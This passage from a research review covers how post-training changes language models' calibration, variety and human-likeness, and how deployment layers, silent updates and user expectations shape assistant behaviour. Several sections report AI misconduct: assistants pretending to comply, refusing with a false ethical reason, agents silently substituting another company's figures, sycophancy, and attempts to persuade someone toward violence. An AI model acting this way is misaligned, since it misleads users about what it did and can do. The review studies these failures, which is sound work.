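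It also suggests an easy remedy, which is to have a program put the assistant's answer into a new user message and ask how likely it is to be correct. In these tests, this lowered the average calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26. Asking the assistant for a percentage in the normal way worked badly. The average error of these percentages was about 0.61 for the assistants and 0.39 for the base models, partly because the test asked about every option in turn and the assistants rated many wrong options as likely to be correct.

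### Asking for a random answer

Overconfidence also makes an assistant's answers less varied. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it gave 42 in 78% of its replies. When they told it not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of its replies. When they asked it to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, it answered A every time. It switched to B when they swapped the two probabilities, so it was evidently responding to the instruction.

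The study measured such failures with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the requested and actual probabilities. If someone asked for 70% A and 30% B and got only A, the distance would be ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. A perfect sampler would score close to zero.

The OLMo 2 base model was already a poor sampler, and every stage of post-training made it worse. Averaged over five requested distributions, the distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after instruction tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

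Jang and colleagues tested whether any further training would have the same effect. They used Qwen2.5, whose developers had made two models from the same base. One was a coding model, made by continuing pretraining on trillions of tokens, largely of code, and the other was the usual assistant. The distance was 0.203 for the base model, 0.168 for the coding model and 0.540 for the assistant. More training on ordinary text and code did not increase the distance, so something about the assistant training must be responsible for the increase.

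Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem. On some of the requests, the log probability of GPT-4o's most likely answer was 14 higher than that of the next one, making it more than a million times as likely. Getting a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2.

Yet GPT-4o knew what the requester wanted. When the researchers asked it to write down the probabilities, or to give a whole list of sample answers in one reply, the average distance was only 0.03, compared with 0.52 when it gave one answer per reply. (OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4o's base model, so nobody outside can say how much of the failure came from post-training.)

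This matters to researchers who use models as stand-ins for survey respondents. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of people and had it answer opinion questions as each person. They repeated some of the calls 50 times each, and 57% of those gave the same answer every time. The combined answers differed from the real survey results by 0.46. Asking the model once to estimate the split of opinion reduced the difference to 0.22.

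### Less variety and less flexibility

Many ordinary requests have more than one good answer. Sorensen and colleagues collected 22 such tasks whose answers a program could check, ran each model 100 times on each task, and counted the different valid answers. When given only a description of the task, the three base models produced an average of 5.8 different valid answers and their assistants 11.7. When also given three sample answers, the base models produced 44.2 and the assistants 20.7.

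The base models did badly without examples because fewer than 20% of their answers were valid. Over 70% of the assistants' answers were valid when they were given only the description, but those answers were repetitive. An assistant is therefore the better choice for a single usable answer to a plain request, though a base model given a few examples may well be better for a long list of different ideas.

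Assistants can also be harder to steer away from their usual answers. In one task, Sorensen and colleagues gave models some of a person's survey answers and had them predict that person's next answer. To do well, a model must let the examples override its general expectations. In 76 comparisons on tasks of this kind, the assistant was significantly less accurate than its base model in 35 and more accurate in 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning in the same format, the assistant was more accurate in 8 of 24 comparisons and less accurate in 2. The assistants could still learn a task from examples, but they were worse at learning about a particular person.

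*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) studied how training can cause such a loss by training models to favor one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individual choice over loyalty to the group. The models soon took that side by default, as intended. With more training, they also increasingly took it when the prompt asked for the other side.

The models might have refused to follow the instruction, or they might have lost the ability to identify the answer it called for. When Dierking and colleagues asked which of two answers expressed the opposing view, the models failed on most of the questions where steering had also failed. A small amount of training on this recognition task brought both recognition and steering in a Llama model back from near zero to over 90%, while its default view mostly stayed the same. Real assistants learn from much more varied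 data, so the experiment demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't show how much it affects any particular product.

### Predicting what people do

Post-training that makes a model act like an ideal assistant may also make it worse at predicting what ordinary people do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. They gave each model the instructions and a participant's earlier choices, then recorded the probability the model assigned to what the participant did next.

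Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for assistants and 0.14 for reasoning models, but it has grown. For Qwen assistants, it rose from 0.02 in version 2 to 0.04 in version 2.5, 0.13 in version 3 and 0.16 in version 3.5. Over the same period, the Qwen base models got better at predicting people.

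The loss of variety explains only part of this. The assistant's top choice also matched the person's less often than before, which wouldn't happen if the assistant had only become too sure of the same predictions. Binz and colleagues suggest that people rely on rules of thumb and make systematic mistakes, and that base models learn these patterns from human text but reasoning training removes them. Telling the models a participant's age, nationality or education made practically no difference.

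Training can also make a model better at predicting people. Researchers trained Centaur on human responses from an earlier, smaller collection, and its predictions improved by 0.28 standard deviations in experiments it hadn't trained on. That gain is about twice the usual loss. The effect therefore depends on the goal of the training. A developer who wants correct answers to logic puzzles has no reason to preserve typical human errors, and most users would prefer a model without them.

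### Skills that weaken, and knowledge that goes unused

Developers have long known that new training can make a neural network forget things. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, argue that checking a model's factual knowledge is too narrow a test for this. They divide a model's behavior into what it can do under ideal prompting (roughly, capability), what it will do by default (roughly, disposition), and how reliably it carries out instructions such as using a tool or keeping to a format. They measure all three with 28 existing benchmarks.

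The seven models were already finished assistants before they were trained further on legal or medical data, so the results describe the effect of one more round of post-training, not the difference between an assistant and its base model. In a controlled comparison, instruction tuning lowered the scores by an average of 12.7% and DPO by less than 3%. DPO could also undo some of the damage from instruction tuning. After instruction tuning on the legal data, the Llama models' answers covered 14.1% less of the relevant information than before, but after DPO was added, they covered 4.8% more than at the start.

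This reverses the usual finding for calibration, where preference training tends to do more harm than instruction tuning. Which of the two methods damages a model more therefore depends on the kind of damage being measured.

Standard tests can miss such changes. After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro and IFEval, but its scores on tests in other languages fell by 16.4%. The largest changes were in default behavior. Gemma models became 54.9% less likely to attempt a task when the request left out information. Thede and colleagues also count shorter replies and less formatting as drift, though many users might prefer them.

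A model can answer wrongly even when it still has the information needed to answer correctly. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, November 2026) tested whether six open base models and their post-trained versions could tell if German texts were written by a person or an AI. Laubrock also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to make the same judgment. On summaries of textbook chapters, most probes were almost perfect, while many of the models' own answers were close to chance.

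One way to score the answers is to pair a random AI text with a random human text and count how often the model leans more toward "AI" for the AI text. Guessing gives 50%. Converted to this scale, Laubrock's results for Gemma 3 12B on the summaries are 88% for the base model and 68% for the assistant. With the same plain prompt, the post-trained model did worse than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons. Apertus's score fell from 62% to 49% at the instruction-tuning stage and then hardly changed. Some models scored well below 50%, which means they took signs of AI writing as signs of a human author.

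The effect depends a good deal on the prompt's wording, and only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with all three prompts that Laubrock tried. Many of the models also gave the same final answer for nearly every text, so a user often wouldn't have seen any difference. Laubrock also swapped activations between the base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus. From the middle layers onward, swapping the activations for the question after the text transferred the change, but swapping those for the text didn't. The tuned models seem to have kept the information about the text and changed how they used it to answer.

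Post-training can also improve this step. Several base models were poor at judging negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", although probes could read the right answer from their activations almost perfectly. Post-training largely fixed the models' answers. Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labeled news articles to OLMo 2's tuning data. The resulting model was better at recognizing AI-written newspaper articles and textbook summaries but did worse than chance on chat messages. Features that distinguish AI-written news articles from human ones can be typical of human chat messages.

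### What developers get in return

Most of these losses concern things few users ask for directly, while the gains affect nearly every request. Raters clearly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, and no later finding about calibration changes that. In the MMLU tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average, and using the chat template added another 1.1. Sorensen and colleagues tested models on questions with a fixed set of permitted answers. The base models put only about half of their probability on those answers, while the assistants put almost all of it there.

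Some of the narrowing is also intended. A person who asks for the boiling point of water wants the same answer every time, and a company doesn't want one reply in fifty to be rude. But the same training narrows the answers when the model should be unsure or when several answers are equally good.

### Getting calibration and variety back

The simplest repair needs no further training. Hu and colleagues mixed the parameters of the base model and the assistant:

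θ(λ) = (1 − λ) · θ_base + λ · θ_assistant

The mixture is the base model at λ = 0 and the assistant at λ = 1. (The main results use a curved path between the two, but the straight line worked in much the same way.) A mixture was often more accurate than either model. For Llama 3.1 8B on GPQA, a mixture with λ = 0.7 scored 33.0%, compared with 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the assistant. Its calibration error was 0.065, compared with the assistant's 0.320. On MMLU-Pro, the best mixtures for the two largest Gemma models were over four points more accurate than the assistants. The researchers found the best λ by trying several, which may exaggerate the smaller gains in accuracy, but the drop in calibration error is much too large to be luck.

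Jang and colleagues ran their sampling test on models along the same straight line. For Qwen2.5, the distance from the requested distribution was 0.198 for the base model, 0.459 for the assistant, and 0.519 for a model a quarter of the way further in the same direction. A mixture of the base model and the assistant should therefore recover some variety too, and Hu and colleagues found mixtures that gave both useful and varied answers.

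As λ moves toward the base model, the mixed model follows instructions less well and produces more toxic text. Mixing also requires the parameters of both models, so users of ChatGPT or Claude can't do it.

Sorensen and colleagues propose Spectrum Tuning, which changes the training data instead. They trained base models on about 39,000 sequences, each with several different answers to one task, such as one person's survey responses or a series of random draws. A model can get a low loss on such data only by spreading its probability over all the plausible answers. Given only a description of the task, the trained models gave 36.7 different valid answers per 100 attempts, about three times as many as the ordinary assistants. But they did worse than those assistants on general tests and often ignored precise requests such as "In five words".

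Developers can also add label smoothing to ordinary instruction tuning, so that the training target leaves a little probability for words other than the one in the example. According to *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, this reduced calibration error for every combination of model and dataset, with hardly any loss of accuracy. Calibration is harder to fix in reinforcement learning. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that earlier methods for improving it also made the model less accurate, and proposes a new one intended to avoid this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that progress is slow because developers optimize what they measure and mostly don't measure calibration.

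Someone with access only to the finished assistant can estimate its confidence by asking the same question in several wordings and checking whether the answers agree. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama 2, a 2023 model. With twelve answers sampled from one wording of a trivia question, agreement among them separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.88 for the base model and 0.79 for the chat version. Spreading the twelve samples over six wordings raised the chat version's AUROC to 0.84 and barely changed the base model's. Each estimate of confidence required twelve answers.

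## What deployment adds: instructions, tools and updates

Comparisons between a base model and the assistant trained from it mostly test the models alone. Someone who opens ChatGPT or Claude, however, uses a trained model inside a larger program. The company can change that program or replace the model without renaming the product.

### What stands between the model and the user

Much of this program works by adding text to what the model reads. The system prompt contains the company's standing instructions, such as the one OpenAI added to Codex to suppress mentions of goblins, and users normally can't see it. The program also gives the model a list of tools, such as web search or code execution, and a format for calling them. When the model writes a call, the program runs the tool and pastes the result into the conversation for the model to continue from. For memory, the program saves notes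 from one conversation and inserts them into later ones. None of this changes the model's parameters, but it changes what the whole system can do, as Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey of how AI systems keep learning.

Filters and routers run outside the model. A filter is often a separate classifier that checks requests or replies and blocks some of them. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) mentions always-on classifiers among the model's safeguards against biological misuse. A router sends each request to one of several models.

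| Part | A task that needs it | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Reporting zero orders for a company that isn't in the database | The model reports a similar company's orders |
| Code execution | Working out 56⁷⁹ × 9206 exactly | The model has to produce 143 digits unaided |
| Web search | Summarizing a page published this morning | The model declines or invents a summary |
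| Memory | Finishing a program from yesterday's conversation | The user has to paste in the program again |
| Filter | Stopping a dangerous reply that a user has tricked the model into writing | The user receives the reply |
| Router | Solving a hard problem when the user hasn't chosen a model | A fast, weaker model answers and gets it wrong |

*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) quotes a conversation in which a real user asked for that multiplication. The assistant could not run code, so it wrote a Python script instead of giving the number. Yet in 2023 OpenAI had started offering ChatGPT's paying subscribers a version of GPT-4 that could run Python. Whether GPT-4 can run code therefore depends on the product, subscription and settings.

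### Capabilities that users wrongly assumed

O'Brien and colleagues studied what people expect an assistant to be able to do. They used WildChat, a collection of conversations from a free website that ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. The site handled only text and had no search, code execution or memory, so a request that depended on one of these suggested that the user misunderstood what the assistant could do.

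Language models screened 11,429 English conversations containing Python code, and at least one researcher read every conversation they flagged. After the team removed duplicates and conversations partly in other languages, 754 remained, and 450 of these showed at least one of eight misconceptions. The four most common were:

| Assumed ability | Conversations | Share with an explicit refusal | Share of users who assumed it again in another conversation |
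|---|---|---|---|
| Reading web pages | 221 | 25.3% | 18% |
| Calculating like a calculator | 85 | 25.9% | 9% |
| Running code | 84 | 35.7% | 10% |
| Producing images, plots or audio | 62 | 62.9% | 0% |

The other four were rare: remembering earlier conversations (8), controlling the user's computer (7), knowing about software released after training (6) and obeying a "clear" command (5). The screening will have missed some cases, so all these counts are minimums. Some users may have been testing the assistant rather than expecting it to succeed.

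The models responded in five ways. Some refused, explaining that they couldn't browse the internet. Some answered with a caveat, for example that a web scraping script might need adjusting to the site's layout. Some substituted a different task, usually by writing code when the user wanted a number or a picture. Some pretended to comply. One of these said it had set a reminder to make a phone call in two days, and another described a linked page it had never seen. The rest attempted the task without mentioning any limits. This works for sums like 1 + 1, but one model incorrectly calculated the Earth's temperature as about 0.6 kelvin, or −272°C, and the user went on to the next problem.

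When a model cannot do what a user asks, a refusal shows the user the limit if the reason given is correct. One model refused to extract data from a website because doing so was supposedly unethical, which would not tell a user that it had no internet access. A caveat about the site's layout gives the user a reason to check the code, but does not reveal that the model never saw the site. Providing code instead of the result also leaves the limit unclear. One user who received plotting code replied that they wanted the plot in the chat window. If the model pretends to comply, the user will think it has the ability. A correct answer to an easy sum can likewise suggest that the model has a calculator, because the answer would look the same either way.

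The repeat rates partly support this. Models refused most requests for images and can't easily fake one in text, and no user was seen asking for one again in a later conversation. Web access had the lowest refusal rate and the most repeats. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that users who got a clear refusal may have left the site. Models also refused calculations about as rarely as web access, yet users repeated the mistake half as often with calculations, so refusals can't be the whole explanation.

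Newer models are less likely to respond as if they had inputs or abilities they lack. OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about images and found that o3, a reasoning model from early 2025, still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 when reasoning. Many assistants can now search the web and run code, so some of the expectations that were wrong on WildChat would be right today. Asking an assistant what it can do is still unreliable. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the interface should show what the assistant can do and which common features are missing.

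### Agents that fill in what is missing

Giving a model tools does not ensure that it uses them well. In *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 traces from agents, which are assistants that use tools to work through a task in several steps. Each trace is a complete record of what a model wrote and what its tools returned during one attempt. Three models (Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1) each made 30 attempts at each of ten tasks involving files, spreadsheets and databases.

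The models repeatedly failed in four ways. They guessed table and column names instead of looking them up, replaced missing items with plausible substitutes, used irrelevant data because it was there, and broke down after repeated errors or when handling large blocks of data. In one case, Granite left out a closing bracket in a tool call and failed to fix it in 19 further attempts.

The substitutions are probably the hardest for a user to notice. In one task, a model had to answer six questions from a database. Some of the questions concerned a company that wasn't in it, and the right answer to those was zero. DeepSeek sometimes found that the company was missing, chose one with a similar name and reported that company's figures. It often mentioned the switch in its working, but the final file contained an ordinary-looking number.

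A short hint in the task raised DeepSeek's success rate from 52.9% to 87.5%, in 240 attempts each with and without it. The hint was to examine the database's structure first and to answer zero if a company was missing. Most of the remaining failures involved missing order statuses, which the hint didn't cover. On a simpler database task, an instruction to begin with the structure raised Granite's successes from 13 out of 30 to 30 out of 30. Roig notes that a company could put such an instruction in the system prompt. Two products built on the same model could then differ this much without users knowing why.

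Granite also failed all 30 attempts to count the customers in a spreadsheet and average their ages. It could have run Python, but it read the file and estimated the answers. DeepSeek used Python and succeeded every time. The distinction between capability and disposition therefore applies to tools too, since an assistant may have a tool and not use it. Roig attributes DeepSeek's advantage to post-training, because an earlier DeepSeek model with the same architecture scored 59.4% on the full test and V3.1 scored 92.2%. All three models date from 2025 and ran without extended reasoning, so current agents may well do better on these tasks.

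### The GPT-5 launch

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT, replacing GPT-4o, o3 and three other models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, GPT-5 includes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a mini version of each that takes over when a user reaches a usage limit. A router chooses between the fast and reasoning models based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needs, and requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI continually trains the router on signals such as when users switch models, so the same question can go to a different model a month later even if none of the models has changed.

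The router failed on the first day. The next day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the "autoswitcher" had been out of action for much of the previous day and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (quoted in Willison, 2025, and in Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*, 2025). Anyone who tried a hard problem on the first day may have been judging the fast model without knowing it. Altman also said that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o and that ChatGPT would make it clearer which model was answering.

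### How much behavior changes between versions

Updates can change an assistant's behavior even when everything works as intended. Many users noticed the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, but other changes show up only when someone repeats a test.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared two tests of GPT-5 in long conversations, both run through OpenAI's API, the interface that other companies' software uses. In August 2025 the model showed about ten times as many harmful behaviors, such as sycophancy, as helpful ones, such as pushing back. In October the ratio was roughly reversed. GPT-4o's results were about the same on both dates, so a change in the testing probably doesn't explain the shift. Both tests used the same model name, but *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI can redirect that name to updated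 versions.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) found a smaller change over a longer period. The study had models act as venture investors and varied the founder's gender, origin and university while keeping the startup's pitch the same. Of four models tested in September 2025, only one was still available in the same way a year later. Its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. The other models' replacements also showed this preference, but to different degrees. Someone who knew the old models could have predicted which founders the new ones would favor, but not how strongly.

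Updates can also make a model safer. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that the latest was about 50 percentage points less likely to try to persuade someone to commit physical violence.

The same version of a model can give different answers to the same question, so a difference between two tests doesn't always come from an update. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that in a well-known 2023 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions, this happened 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4's attempt at a database function passed every test one day, and its attempt the next day failed one. The paper suggests that Anthropic's infrastructure had changed, but with only one attempt a day, chance is at least as good an explanation.

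### Better on average, worse on some questions

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, measures change between versions as

D = Pr[ g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x) ]

Here x is a request and g is the kind of outcome it gets, such as an answer or a refusal. g can also be whether an answer is right or wrong. Suppose the old version gets 80 of 100 questions right and the new one gets 85, having fixed 15 mistakes and made 10 new ones. Accuracy has risen by 5 points, but D is 25%. A user who relied on the 80 right answers has lost 10 of them, or 12.5%.

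Sheng and Lu (2026) call these losses negative flips. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, they studied five updates to small open models, which raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. They always took each model's most likely next word, so random sampling did not cause the flips. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale, which the test counts as correct, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. On one set of programming problems, each old version solved between 43 and 125, and its replacement failed 10 to 17 of those.

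Sheng and Lu then looked for warning signs. The new model's confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions. On harder mathematics and programming, it often helped to add a measure of how much the update had changed the probabilities of the words in the answer. No single sign worked best everywhere, and most require access to the models' internal numbers, which users of closed assistants don't have.

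The effect of a model update also depends on how the prompt is worded. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) had models judge how relevant documents were to a search. When the researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Flash to version 3.5, the rate at which correct judgments became wrong was 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another. A company that wrote its prompt for the old model may therefore lose more from an update than the developer's tests suggest.

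### What developers disclose

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) checked what nine developers publish about changes after release. All nine offer dated or numbered model names through their APIs, but only two publicly list the version each general name currently stands for. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" kept its name through ten releases in nineteen months. None of the seven developers with a comparable chatbot says which dated version the chatbot uses, so a year after Altman's promise, ChatGPT's users still couldn't find this out.

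Eight of the nine keep a public log of changes, but these logs cover launches and prices better than changes in behavior, and only two flag changes that affect safety. Seven publish numerical safety results. None lets outsiders confirm that the model they are using, with its current system prompt and filters, is the one the developer tested. Abraham and Bucknall could examine only public information, so they can't say how often unannounced changes happen.

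Developers also decide when to retire a model. Facchini found that providers promised between zero and six months' notice, and that in the only two cases that could be checked, the provider gave less notice than it had promised.

The same model can behave differently depending on which company runs it. Microsoft's Azure service applies default content filters to GPT-5 that OpenAI's own API doesn't, so a request that works on one may fail on the other. A host can also keep a model version fixed. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a code computed from its contents and keeps old versions available, so a tester can return later and confirm that nothing has changed.

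## How users predict what an assistant can do

Most users never see a developer's test results, and many don't know which version of a model is answering them. They judge an assistant by the answers it has already given them. If it explains one tax rule well, they may trust it with another, and perhaps with a contract. People judge each other this way too, and it usually works, because someone who can solve a differential equation can almost always add. It works less well for assistants with jagged capability, meaning they do some tasks well but fail at others that look similar or easier.

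### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this kind of inference the human generalization function. Let b(x | f) be a person's belief, from 0 to 1, that model f will answer question x correctly. Let b(x | x′, f) be the same belief after the person has seen how f answered a different question, x′. The researchers measured the change:

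Δ = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

The survey's participants came from Prolific, an online service that recruits people for research. Each person estimated how likely a language model was to get a question right, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then could revise the estimate. The survey didn't name any models. Its 16,347 questions came from the 57 subjects in MMLU and from 22 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a test designed to be difficult for language models.

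In a pilot survey with random pairs of questions, most answers did not change anyone's beliefs, so the researchers ran the main survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and then used more pairs of that kind. Because they looked for informative pairs, the 18,972 examples they collected are better evidence of how people generalize than of how often they do so.

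People's reactions were fairly predictable. On 492 new question pairs, BERT separated those that changed people's beliefs from those that didn't with an AUROC of 0.81. A formula that used only whether the model's first answer was right scored 0.60, and one that also used whether both questions came from the same task scored 0.69. GPT-4 scored 0.64, but it had only ten examples in its prompt, while BERT had trained on more than 18,000.

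Mistakes changed people's minds more than successes did. For random pairs of questions, BERT predicted an average 46% chance that a person's belief would change after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. For example, people are likely to change their view of whether a model can answer a hard chemistry question if it fails a basic question about color, but probably not if it gets the color question right.

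Some of these inferences failed badly with Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model. It correctly worked out an economic quantity but got a basic arithmetic problem wrong. It kept track of players swapping positions in a soccer match, then failed on an almost identically worded problem. It also answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy but couldn't tell which of two short stories described something clearly wrong. In each case, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

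### When a more capable model is harder to judge

These errors matter because people choose which tasks to give a model. A benchmark uses a fixed set of questions, so a model's score on it is

Σ p(x) · t(x, f(x))

where p(x) is the share of the benchmark made up by question x, and t is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Vafa and colleagues replace p(x) with h(x | f), the share of each question among those that people actually choose to give the model:

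Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

An improvement to the model can change h as well as t. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. Users notice that the first model is limited and give it only arithmetic, so it gets everything right. They conclude that the second is good at mathematics and give it all three subjects. If they ask the same number of questions in each subject, it gets a third wrong, although it can do everything the first model can.

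To see how far real models had this problem, the researchers scored eight of them on each question as follows:

score = y · b + α · (1 − y) · (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't, and b is people's belief that it would, as estimated by BERT. The number α sets how much wrong answers matter. It corresponds to a person who uses the model only when their belief is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. The researchers then divided each model's total by the highest total it could have had. These are the results for four of the eight models:

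| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at the 50% and 90% thresholds and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

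The differences at 99% are small, however. At that threshold, almost all the weight is on questions the model got wrong, so the score is roughly how much people doubted, on average, that the model would get those questions right. They would have been about 62% confident in GPT-4 on the questions it failed, and about 61% in Alpaca on those it failed. Dividing by each model's own highest total also removes any credit for making fewer mistakes. The result is evidence that GPT-4's mistakes were no easier to foresee than a much weaker model's, but it doesn't show that a cautious user would have been better off with Alpaca.

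### Judging an assistant like a student

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suggest that people make such mistakes because they assume performance depends on a single ability and the difficulty of the task, much as a teacher does when marking an exam. People then take failure on an easy question as a sign of low ability, and success on a hard one as a sign of high ability.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong students get 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, and weak students get 70% and 20%. By Bayes' rule, one answer changes the probability that the student is strong as follows:

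| What the teacher sees | Probability that the student is strong |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 |
| Fails an easy question | 0.14 |
| Fails a hard question | 0.33 |
| Passes an easy question | 0.58 |
| Passes a hard question | 0.75 |

This is good reasoning about students. It goes wrong for an AI if the teacher relies on what people find difficult, which Dreyfuss and Raux call human projection. In their theory, the difficulty that a user perceives is a mixture:

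perceived difficulty = λ · δ_human + (1 − λ) · δ_AI

At λ = 0 the user correctly judges what is difficult for the AI, and at λ = 1 the user assumes that the same things are difficult for the AI as for people.

The researchers tested this with 414 multiple-choice mathematics questions from TIMSS, an international school test. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for adults recruited online. It failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of human difficulty. The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 people to predict those of a randomly chosen person. When the share of people who failed a question was 10 percentage points higher, participants' predicted success rate was 6.5 points lower for a person and 3.2 points lower for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's actual success rate barely changed. Participants evidently expected human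 difficulty to matter less for ChatGPT than for a person, but they still overestimated its effect. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy question than when it failed a hard one.

Human difficulty is relevant to AI performance on other tests, and Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim that it is always irrelevant. Its relevance depends on how closely it matches difficulty for a particular model on a particular type of task, which a user generally doesn't know.

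Projection can also make people give up on a useful assistant. Dewey is a chatbot that answers parents' questions, mostly well. Researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents one of two versions of its real failures. Other parents had rated the two versions equally useless but found the mistakes in one more understandable. For example, if someone asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one doesn't help, but it is closer to the question than advice on baby food.

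The stranger mistakes reduced people's belief in the chatbot Dewey's performance by 80% more than the understandable ones did. Of the people who saw the stranger mistakes, 39% chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others, and 1.3% went on to use Dewey, compared with 3.3%. It would be worrying if a person answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food, but a chatbot may occasionally make this mistake and still be right most of the time.

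People can also underestimate AI without seeing it fail. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues studied people who practiced writing with an AI tool. Forecasters expected this practice to help less than personal feedback from experienced human editors, but it improved people's skill more.

### From evasive answers to plausible wrong ones

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) examined whether users could tell where a model was safe to use. The study compared older and newer models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, from an international research project. The models varied in size, and some had gone through instruction tuning or training on human feedback. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science, and transformations such as rewriting a date in another format.

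The researchers used three measures. Difficulty concordance is how closely a model's errors match what people find hard. Task avoidance is how often the model declines or evades a question. Prompting stability is whether the model gives equally good answers when a question is reworded.

The models generally did better on questions that people found easier, but even the large, heavily trained ones could not be trusted completely at any level of difficulty. These models were also less sensitive to wording, though their answers to some questions still depended on it. The biggest change was that they avoided fewer questions than earlier models, which had often done so. OODA Loop's *Bigger AI chatbots more inclined to spew nonsense* reports that the larger and more refined models were more accurate, but that wrong answers made up a greater share of their remaining failures.

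In an invented example, an old model gets 40 of 100 questions right, declines 40 and gets 20 wrong, while its successor gets 70 right, declines 2 and gets 28 wrong. If declining counts as a failure, wrong answers have risen from a third of failures to 93%. Whether the new model is less reliable depends on the user. Someone who believes every answer will now believe 28 false ones instead of 20, though the share of given answers that are wrong has fallen slightly, from 33% to 29%. Someone who can look up whatever the model declines now gets 38 fewer useful warnings.

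Users would lose much less if they could spot wrong answers, but the people who checked answers for the study often accepted them. Restricting the models to easy questions didn't solve the problem. In AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Schellaert concludes that having users correct the errors "is not the solution", because they rely on the models too much. The models also became less likely to avoid answering, as one would expect from training that scores "I don't know" below a guess.

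In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected examples of the same problems in four models from 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence", but it turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On some of the hardest problems, the o1 models worked for 50 to 140 seconds or more and then answered wrongly instead of declining. The researchers picked these examples to show that the problems still existed, so we can't tell from them how common the problems were.

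### Models from 2025 and 2026

These results all come from older models. In at least one later test, avoidance changed in the opposite direction, with GPT-5 far less likely than o3 to give confident answers to OpenAI's questions about missing images. The test covers only one kind of unanswerable question, so it doesn't show that newer models decline to answer whenever they should.

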